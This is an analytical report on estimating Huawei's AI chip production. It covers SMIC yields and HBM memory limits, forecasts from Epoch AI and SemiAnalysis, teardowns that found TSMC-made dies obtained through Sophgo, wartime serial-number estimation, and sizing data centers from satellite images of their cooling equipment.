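Smaller dies make output less sensitive to defects. Raising the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the number of 910Cs but reduces the number of 950s by only a third. Each 950 provides about 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.81 for the 910C, so switching to the 950 increases total computing power by less than it increases the number of chips. At a defect density of 0.1, the wafers would provide about 125,000 H100e a month as 910Cs and 181,000 as 950s. At 0.2, they would provide about 64,000 as 910Cs and nearly twice as much, 122,000, as 950s. Huawei therefore gains most from the smaller design if SMIC's yields are bad.

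SMIC's die yields are the least certain part of the calculation. SemiAnalysis calls them poor on SMIC's best production lines and blames an immature process, export controls and the size of the Ascend dies, but it gives no percentage. Its forecasts use yields below those of TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and it thinks SMIC will very likely do better than it assumed. The formula may also underestimate yields, because makers can sell dies with a few faulty blocks. The 75% packaging yield is an assumption. Using Epoch AI's figure of 80% would raise every chip count in the table by about 7%.

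The calculation is also useful for checking claims. SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month to make "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size even if every die worked. SemiAnalysis probably meant millions a year, since 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 5 to 10 million good dies a year at the two lower defect rates. It also said that single-digit percentages of SMIC's advanced capacity could make more than a million dies, which is consistent with the calculation if it means a year's output. A million good dies a year would take about 2,000 to 4,000 wafers a month, or 4% to 9% of the 45,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated for the end of 2025.

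SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. These figures may leave out the factories Huawei is building for itself. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, after buying almost none in 2022. Analysts track such purchases to estimate how much factories could produce, much as the CIA measured the floors of aircraft plants, but neither method shows what the factories actually make. A machine that can print AI chips can also print phone processors, and SemiAnalysis says SMIC used only a fairly small share of its capacity for Ascend dies because phone processors made better business sense.

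### Memory as the limit

A chip needs both working dies and memory, so the input that runs out first sets the output:

C = P × min(G ÷ k, M ÷ m)

G is the number of good dies, M is the number of HBM stacks, and m is the number of stacks in each chip. A 910C has two dies and 128 gigabytes of memory, which takes eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Huawei used.

At the defect rate of 0.2, 10,000 wafers a month would yield about 106,000 pairs of good dies, which need about 850,000 HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in all of 2026. Roughly a sixth of SMIC's advanced capacity would use up a year of Chinese HBM in about ten weeks. After that, more wafers or better yields would only produce more dies without memory.

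SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT's HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, but that Huawei could make over 5 million if it had memory for every die. By the chain of calculations above, 5 million chips would take about 27,000 to 53,000 wafers a month, or about half to nearly nine tenths of SMIC's expected capacity for 2026. Like the figure of ten Bisons a month, the 5 million is a true measure of capacity but a poor predictor of output.

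Huawei avoided this limit in 2024 and 2025 by using foreign memory. Washington announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, and Chinese firms had about 13 million in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks per chip. The advance notice helped Huawei a great deal, and SemiAnalysis adds that the press had been reporting the coming rules for months.

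Forecasts of Chinese HBM output can be too high because analysts usually state capacity as the rate at the end of a year. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and would reach 30,000 in 2026. If a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, only wafers started from August 2025 to July 2026 count toward 2026. If the rate also climbs steadily through 2026, those wafers add up to about 86,000 to 111,000, depending on how much CXMT made in late 2025, whereas multiplying 30,000 by twelve gives 360,000. Epoch AI says that accounting for the delay and the gradual increase reduces Huawei's estimated output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

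### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 by adding up four supplies of memory. The H100e column counts each Ascend 950 as 0.505 of an H100 and each 910C as 0.81.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 348,000 |
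| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 888,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimate of Huawei's output is 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output would be a little under 4% of Nvidia's. At the lower conversion of 0.40 H100e for the 910C, Huawei's total drops to about 715,000 H100e, or about 3% of Nvidia's.

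The four parts are not equally reliable. The largest, 750,000, is a sales plan that Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT made enough LPDDR, the slower type of memory, to support hundreds of thousands of chips. It is also not certain that the 950PR uses LPDDR, which it infers partly from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

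The 430,000 starts from what was left of the foreign stockpile. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, and that it had made 300,000 older 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs from late 2024 through 2025:

Received: 13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB

Used: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB

Left: 45 million GB, enough for 45 million × 0.8 ÷ 128 = about 280,000 chips

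The 0.8 in the last two lines is the packaging yield. The remaining 150,000 chips come from HBM that Huawei probably smuggled in 2025, which let it save some of the stockpile. The 280,000 is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small change in either one changes it a lot. It would fall to 150,000 if Huawei got 70% of the stacks and rise to 410,000 if it got 90%.

Smuggled memory is the least certain supply. Epoch AI cites allegations that two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, were sending HBM to China. It estimates the amount by treating their revenue above the usual level as smuggling and dividing by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Memory for 80,000 chips would cost about $144 million, so an ordinary good year at either company could be mistaken for smuggling. SemiAnalysis thought in September 2025 that this route had closed, because the distributors'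 revenue had returned to normal. Epoch AI calls its figure highly speculative, but removing it would lower the total by only 5%.

The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and Epoch AI notes that this matches its own estimate. The match is weaker support than it seems, because half of the estimate already comes from a report of Huawei's plans. Huawei's revenue target is a slightly more independent check. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or $8,000 for each of 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000. At that price, 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. That seems low for chips with 128 gigabytes of memory. Either the 950DT is cheaper than Epoch AI assumes, or Huawei keeps many chips for its own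 data centers, or it expects to sell fewer than 1.5 million.

SemiAnalysis had been much more pessimistic in September 2025, when it predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 if smuggling stopped, and fewer than a million without more foreign HBM. The disagreement comes mostly from the 950PR, which needs no HBM. The two estimates of how many chips Chinese HBM will support are close, at 240,000 from Epoch AI and 250,000 to 300,000 from SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading models. Huawei used it anyway, for the stage in which the chip reads the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed. A chipmaker can respond to a shortage of one input by changing the chip's design.

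Logic dies look plentiful compared with memory. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter and an 80% packaging yield, Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would take about 7,700 wafers a month, or 17% of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. The chips would use nearly all of that capacity only if defects reached about 0.5 per square centimeter, a rate at which half of even Huawei's small phone chips would fail. So we can conclude that memory is the limit without knowing SMIC's yield.

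### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

For later years, Epoch AI assumes that the foreign stockpile is gone and estimates how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In this estimate, CXMT's HBM production rises to 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei's share falls from 75% to 65% because other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also want memory. XMC, a smaller memory maker, adds a tenth as much and sells it all to Huawei. Huawei would then make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output.

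That is only slightly more than the 880,000 H100e expected for 2026, even though Chinese HBM supports about eight times as much computing power by then. Most of the growth in Chinese HBM would make up for the loss of the stockpile and the 950PR. The 2028 estimate may be too low because it leaves out successors to the 950PR. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no more chips with slower memory, but that these plans can change if the shortage is severe.

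Epoch AI splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The first number in each line is how many times more usable HBM Nvidia has than China's memory makers can supply to Huawei. The second is how many times more computing power Nvidia's chips have per gigabyte than Huawei's. Memory is still Huawei's larger disadvantage in 2028, but its chips' lower computing power per gigabyte matters almost as much. If Huawei used more processor silicon per gigabyte to compensate, it would need more wafers, and SMIC's capacity and yields could again limit production.

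Huawei would still trail Nvidia even if the forecast of its output were far too low. Epoch AI tested a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, at a cost of over $40 billion. Its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The comparison with Nvidia is therefore much more reliable than the forecast of Huawei's own output, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

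The forecast could fail in the way the bomber forecast did, though probably in the other direction. Huawei's intentions are fairly clear, since it publishes its plans and Chinese buyers want more AI chips than they can get. CXMT's intentions are less clear. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will use about 9% of its wafers for HBM in 2026 and 20% in 2028, with the rest going to ordinary memory. It also says that China could easily make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. CXMT cannot switch at will, because it needs special tools to drill through the memory dies and stack them, and its yields have to improve. But within those limits, the company and the Chinese government decide what share goes to HBM. An analyst who treats CXMT's planned share as fixed could make a similar mistake to American analysts in the 1960s, who wrongly expected the Soviets to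 build fewer missiles than they could.

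## Teardowns and the TSMC-made dies in Huawei's AI chips

Analysts can calculate Huawei's output from SMIC's wafers only if SMIC made the dies. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyzes chips, took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's best AI chip, and found that TSMC had made its die. The United States had barred TSMC in 2020 from making chips for Huawei. Huawei had built up a large stock of these dies, which helps explain why estimates of its 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips.

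### How a teardown identifies the maker

heise online's *Surprise* reports that TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card for servers, and ground down its processor. In a teardown like this, analysts usually X-ray the package first to see how many dies and memory stacks it contains, then open it and photograph the dies. They remove the wiring one layer at a time, photographing each layer under an electron microscope, and cut through a die to see the transistors from the side. From these images they can measure features a few dozen nanometers across, such as the spacing between transistor gates and the area of a single memory cell.

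Chips made on the same process at one factory have nearly the same feature dimensions, and these differ slightly between factories, so analysts can help identify a new die's maker by comparing it with dies of known origin. TechInsights had reference dies from both likely makers, SMIC and TSMC. In 2023 it had identified SMIC as the maker of the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Stops Supplying Customer, After Discovery Of Restricted Chip*. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis*, a list of its studies, attributes the original Ascend 910, which was in production by 2019, to TSMC's N7+ process.

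Photographs of the layout are less informative. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared pictures of the 910 and 910B dies and found that the 910B had fewer cores, so it was a new design. The article attributed the new die to SMIC, as most people did at the time, but the pictures showed only Huawei's design, not which company made the die. According to the article, the 910 package contains one AI processor, one die for input and output, four memory stacks and two dummy dies that do no computing. When analysts estimate Huawei's output from dies, they count only the AI processors.

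### Sophgo's order

TechInsights told TSMC about the die before publishing its findings. The TechInsights report was dated October 9, 2024, according to Asia Times, and TSMC shipped nothing to the customer involved after October 11. Taiwan's economics ministry, which did not know the customer's name, said the customer was a client from before the 2020 controls (Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024)).

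When Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) made the finding public on October 22, it was unclear how Huawei had obtained the die. Huawei could have been using up a stock from 2020, since it had stockpiled TSMC chips before the ban and put one in a laptop as late as the end of 2023. As heise online pointed out, TSMC could also still have been supplying Huawei, perhaps through another company, or SMIC could have copied TSMC's process more exactly than expected.

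Five days later, Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Edge Malaysia, that a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B. TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. TSMC's 2024 annual report supports this account. In it, TSMC says it told US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a restricted entity might have obtained one type of chip it had made for a customer. This makes it unlikely that the chip was a very good copy made by SMIC.

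The companies' denials vary in how well they fit the evidence:

- TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. This can be true, because it sold the dies to Sophgo.
- Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". It had held no launch event, but Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of the chips in 2023.
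- Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. This is the hardest denial to reconcile with the matching order, though Reuters could not determine how the die had reached Huawei's product.

Sophgo designs chips and is affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment, so Epoch AI's description of it as a shell company seems too simple. An established customer with its own products would have attracted less suspicion than a company that existed only on paper.

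There is also disagreement about how much TSMC should have known. TSMC argues that a chipmaker has limited information about who ends up using its products. But Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that the design was for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China (Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025)). Heim's argument is stronger than TSMC's if the chip exceeded the legal performance limit, because TSMC would then have needed a license whoever the final user was.

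In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were suitable for AI and made on 7-nanometer or newer processes. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on its trade blacklist.

### The possible fine and the number of dies

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so $1 billion corresponds to about $500 million in sales. Epoch AI gives the same figure for the wafers Huawei bought through Sophgo in 2024.

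Fines have often been far below the maximum. Seagate paid $300 million for shipping over $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei, about 27% of their value. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipments worth about $72 million, according to BIS (2026). Applied Materials paid the maximum, $252 million, for $126 million worth of equipment that went to SMIC. At these three rates, the fine on $500 million in sales would be about $140 million, $250 million or $1 billion.

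Notebookcheck wrongly reported in 2025 that TSMC had already been fined $1 billion. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls that penalty the second-highest in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security. Seagate's was higher, so a $1 billion fine for TSMC would have made Applied Materials' penalty the third-highest.

Estimates range from 2 to 3 million dies. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited government officials who said TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and Huawei had all of them. Heim put the number at nearly 3 million, and SemiAnalysis at more than 2.9 million. The officials gave a minimum, so the figures don't conflict.

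The dollar figure is consistent with the higher estimate. If TSMC charged about $10,000 for a 7-nanometer wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, so the whole order would hold about 4 million, and 2.9 million good dies would mean a yield of about 72%. That is plausible for a process TSMC had been running for years. The check is weak, though, because the wafer price is an assumption.

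### The Ascend 910C

The 910C uses two dies where the 910B uses one. TechInsights (2025) announced on August 25 that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with older-generation HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

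Reports of this teardown disagreed about what TSMC had made and when. KevinK collected several versions in *TechInsights Teardown*, a thread on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. The thread's title says the 910C contains "CPU dies from TSMC from 2020", while a summary in the thread says TSMC made the dies in October 2024.

In a statement quoted by Notebookcheck, TSMC said the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced one. TSMC must therefore have made the die before then. The 2020 date is also wrong, because TSMC's legal sales to Huawei ended that year and these dies came from wafers that Sophgo ordered later. The 2020 date may come from confusion with the original Ascend 910, which TSMC did make legally. An article copied into the same thread gives the 910C's 16-bit speed as 256 trillion operations per second, which is the speed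 of the 2019 chip and less than a third of the 910C's.

The dies are AI processors, not CPUs (the general-purpose processors that run a computer). Each includes a few general-purpose cores, which may be why the dies were mistaken for CPUs.

The memory probably came from the stockpile that Chinese companies built before the HBM controls of December 2024. According to the article in the thread, Samsung and SK Hynix both said they stopped doing business with Huawei when US restrictions took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sold 11.4 million HBM stacks directly to Chinese customers, who passed them on to Huawei. Both accounts can be true, since Samsung could sell to other Chinese companies until the HBM controls took effect.

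### 200,000 chips or 800,000

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend chip "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025); quoted by Colaco). SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both put the actual number of chips at about 800,000. A company with a stock of foreign dies can ship far more chips than its own suppliers can make.

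Whether the stock of TSMC-made dies was large enough depends on how many Huawei needed. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascends in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Suppose SMIC made the dies for 200,000 of these chips and TSMC made the dies for the other 605,000. If those 605,000 were all 910Cs, which use two dies each, they needed 1.21 million dies, or about 1.5 million if 80% of packages work. The total would be lower if some were 910Bs, which need only one die each.

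Huawei had already used some of the stock in 2024, when it shipped 507,000 Ascends, most of them 910Bs. If TSMC had made all the dies in those chips, Huawei would have used between 630,000 and 950,000 TSMC dies that year, depending on how many of the chips were 910Cs.

| | 2.9 million TSMC dies | 2 million TSMC dies |
|---|---|---|
| Left after 2024 | 1.95–2.27 million | 1.05–1.37 million |
| Needed for the 605,000 chips | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
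| Left after 2025 | 440,000–750,000 | none, and 150,000–460,000 short |

A stock of 2.9 million dies could account for the whole gap between 200,000 and 805,000 chips, and a stock of 2 million could account for 70% to 90% of it. The real shortfall in the second case would be smaller, because SMIC made some of the dies for 2024. Huawei would also have needed about 6 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory for the 605,000 additional chips, a little under half of the 13 million that Chinese firms had.

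This calculation shows that Huawei could have made the chips this way. The teardown of the 910C makes it likely that it did.

It is less clear what Kessler was counting, but the figure makes more sense as an estimate of chips with Chinese processor dies and memory from anywhere. You and colleagues suspected that it covered chips made without any foreign parts, which is unlikely because of the number of Chinese HBM stacks required. At eight stacks each, 200,000 working 910Cs would have needed about 2 million, allowing for packaging losses. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make that many in all of 2026, when its production would be much larger.

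Even on that reading, the figure looks low, and SemiAnalysis thinks it is far too low. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 200,000 910Cs would take about 2,000 wafers a month, or roughly 4% of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. The figure may therefore be based on how many wafers officials thought SMIC was setting aside for Huawei's AI chips. If SMIC set aside more, Huawei used fewer TSMC dies in 2025 and had more left for 2026.

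The teardowns made the high figures for Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 more believable, but they also made those figures weaker evidence of Chinese factories' ability, since analysts could no longer assume that SMIC had made the dies in every Ascend on the market. The effect on China's total is large. At 80% packaging yield, 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.16 million 910Cs, or about 940,000 H100e, which is twice the computing power of all the AI chips that Nvidia and AMD had legally sold to China. At the lower conversion rate of 0.40 H100e per 910C, the two amounts are about equal.

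### After the stock runs out

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. The table gives a similar date, since the 440,000 to 750,000 dies left in the first column would last three to six months at Huawei's 2025 rate of 910C production. The table does not independently confirm the forecast, because the 2.9 million and the shipment figures also come from SemiAnalysis.

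Losing these dies should hurt Huawei less than losing foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026 from its remaining foreign HBM. Those chips need about 1.1 million dies, and the TSMC stock would cover 175,000 to 300,000 of the chips. SMIC would have to make the dies for the remaining chips, at most about 255,000. Even with the defect rate above, that would take only about 2,500 wafers a month.

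Huawei may still be getting other chips from TSMC. SemiAnalysis believes that shell companies have ordered the switches that connect the chips in Huawei's largest systems, and that TSMC made Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor on a 5-nanometer process, a generation ahead of the Ascend dies. Getting these parts from TSMC would free SMIC's best production lines to make more Ascend dies.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rule whose weakness Sophgo's order had exposed. Chipmakers can no longer rely on a customer's specifications to judge how powerful a design is, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026). The rule covers processes as old as 16 nanometers, and TSMC has reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers.

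### What a few samples can show

A teardown is excellent evidence that something happened at least once, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens. If TechInsights found a TSMC die in an Ascend 950, that single sample would prove a new leak, because Huawei introduced the design after TSMC cut off Sophgo.

Suppose TSMC made a share p of the dies in a product, and analysts take apart n chips chosen at random. The chance that all of them contain TSMC dies is

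pⁿ

If TSMC made 37% of the dies, the chance that three randomly sampled chips would all have TSMC dies is about 5%. Finding TSMC dies in all three would therefore rule out only a TSMC share below about 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. SMIC could still have made nearly two thirds of the dies. To show at the same level that TSMC made at least 95% of them, analysts would need to find TSMC dies in 59 chips in a row.

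The samples aren't random either. TechInsights had its 910C by August 2025, in the chip's first year on the market, when Huawei still had many TSMC dies. Chips from 2026 may carry the same name but be different inside. The 910B probably had more than one source too, since it appeared in servers as early as 2022, and SemiAnalysis counts both TSMC and SMIC dies in Huawei's output. The estimates of 2 to 3 million dies came from officials and analysts who had other information, not from the teardowns.

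### Serial numbers on German tanks

During the Second World War, Allied analysts did estimate production quantities from captured equipment. Ordinary intelligence methods had failed badly, and analysts had projected German output from prewar figures and British or American experience, much as the CIA later did with Soviet bombers. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how a group at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on German tires in 1943, then those on tanks and other weapons.

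The idea is simple if a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose analysts have k numbers, and the highest is m. Of the numbers up to m, they have not seen m − k. These unseen numbers fall into k gaps, one below each observed number, so the average gap is m/k − 1. It is reasonable to expect a gap of about the same size above the highest number, which gives an estimate of the total:

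N = m + m/k − 1

Ruggles and Brodie's group used this reasoning on the rubber-tired wheels of a Panther tank. One company's tires had about 20 mold numbers, the highest being 77, so the formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 molds. The analysts made similar estimates for two other companies and asked British manufacturers how many wheels a mold could produce. They estimated from the wheels of two tanks that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, and the actual number was 276.

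Tank chassis were harder because the Germans gave each producer separate blocks of numbers and left some unused. The analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers, many from captured documents. They noticed that numbers near the start of each hundred appeared more often than those near the end, and used this pattern to estimate how many were missing. The table compares their monthly figures with the official Allied view of August 1942 and with German records.

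| Month | Serial-number estimate | Earlier Allied estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for the first month and within 10% for the other two. The earlier estimates were four to eight times too high. These monthly figures are a better guide to how well the method worked than the neater comparison in R-bloggers' *German Tanks, Statistical Intelligence*, which gives an estimate of 256 tanks a month against a true figure of 255.

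This kind of estimate doesn't work for AI chip dies, mainly because they have no public sequence of numbers. A factory prints every die of a design from the same set of masks, so the circuits are identical. Many makers store an identification code electronically on each die, but outsiders usually cannot interpret it, and a contract chipmaker's lot numbers can run across many customers' products. The masks don't help the way the tire molds did, because one set can print thousands of wafers. Huawei could print numbers on its finished packages, but it has no reason to make them consecutive.

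The small number of samples is a lesser problem. If Huawei did number its packages in order, an estimate from three randomly chosen chips would typically be off by about a quarter, which is easily accurate enough to tell 200,000 from 800,000.

Even a perfect count of dies could overstate the number of AI chips. The London group estimated from numbered parts that Germany had made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. The real number was probably no more than 6,000, because the factories had plenty of parts but ran short of sheet metal for final assembly. Huawei likewise can't finish all its chips when it has more dies than memory to go with them.

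## Estimating data-center computing power from satellite images

Huawei's chips are too small to see in satellite images, but the buildings that house them are visible. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove, usually with rows of fans on the roof or beside the walls. Analysts at Epoch AI count and measure these fans in satellite images to estimate how much power the servers can draw, and then how many AI chips the building could hold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out each step. The power estimate is fairly good, but the chip estimate is much less certain because it depends on the type of chip inside, which the images cannot show.

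### Finding the site

Epoch AI usually learns about a data center from news reports, company announcements, social media posts or other databases. It learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from The New York Times. If analysts know only the county, they search images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose images are free and frequent but too coarse to show a cooling fan. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land, and confirmed that they were Amazon's by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. CORONA's interpreters similarly recognized Soviet missile complexes by their resemblance to the test ranges.

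Data centers look like warehouses from above, so analysts check for equipment that a warehouse doesn't need:

- Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top. In some images the fans appear only as dark holes.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in a row beside the building.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid. American substations are open gray lots full of metal equipment, but in China a rectangular building often covers the substation, and only the cables are visible.

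Analysts also have to decide which buildings belong to the same data center. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are less than about 10 km apart. Rankings of the largest data centers depend partly on this rule.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. It then calculates power with two formulas:

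IT power = C × U ÷ h

Total facility power = IT power × PUE

C is the capacity of one cooling unit and U is the number of units. The cooling overhead, h, accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

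One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model put their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute make one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

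The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both are for cooling capacity, not IT power. The ratio of cooling capacity to IT power should be between 1 and the PUE of 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling could serve 175 to 210 MW of IT equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which also draws on regulatory filings, lists only about 79 MW for each building. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized the towers for very hot days or future servers. An analyst using only the image would have estimated more than twice the listed power.

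Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which for an estimate of 100 MW means between 71 and 140 MW. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another figure to compare against, such as an estimate of power from a known number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these cases, so it will probably do somewhat worse at new sites. Product specifications suggest that the error could be as large as a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

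Mistaking one type of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. A cooling tower evaporates water, which removes far more heat per fan than blowing air over a coil. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW. That was so unrealistic for a building of that size that the analysts noticed the mistake, and they later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. If the same mistake had doubled the estimate for an ordinary building, they might have missed it, especially in China, where they have studied far fewer sites.

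In the United States, analysts can often check the model against documents. Companies need air-quality permits for diesel generators, which list the number of generators and their capacity. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on total power, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Permits are much harder to find for many sites abroad.

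### From megawatts to chips

If a company discloses the number of chips at a site, Epoch AI can calculate power without looking at the cooling. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip and by 1.14, which covers networking and other IT equipment. It considers this more trustworthy than the cooling model. Usually the number of chips is unknown, so the calculation has to go the other way:

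N = IT power ÷ (p × s × 1.14)

N is the number of chips, p is the rated power of one chip, and s is a server's total power divided by the power of its chips. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines the last two factors into 1.74, so other equipment adds 0.74 watts for every watt of chip power. Multiplying N by each chip's computing power relative to an H100 gives the site's total in H100-equivalents.

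The power of one chip depends on the model, which analysts usually infer from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service about one quarter after their sale. It would therefore assume that a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s, and that a Google building from early 2026 holds two generations of Google's own TPU chips. Owners sometimes supply better evidence. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a note in which Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operational at one site, based on turbines that looked connected and earlier tweets from Elon Musk.

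The choice of chip matters more than any error in counting fans. Epoch AI gives all five buildings at Google's Omaha site the same power but very different amounts of computing:

| Building | Operational | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
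| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

If the forecast is right, the fifth building will have ten times the computing power of the first for the same electricity. Google has not started on the last two buildings, so their figures depend on chips it has yet to install. But the third building already has nearly three times as much as the first.

The largest sites follow a similar trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site doubles every 7 months and the record for electric power every 10. Computing power per watt at the record sites therefore doubles about every 23 months:

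1 ÷ (1/7 − 1/10) ≈ 23

An analyst who misdates a building by two years could estimate its electrical power correctly and still be wrong about its computing power by a factor of two.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones (West, South and North) of nearly identical three-story buildings. But in the North zone, one building had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded from the limited cooling that the North zone probably does not hold powerful AI chips, and they left it out of their estimate.

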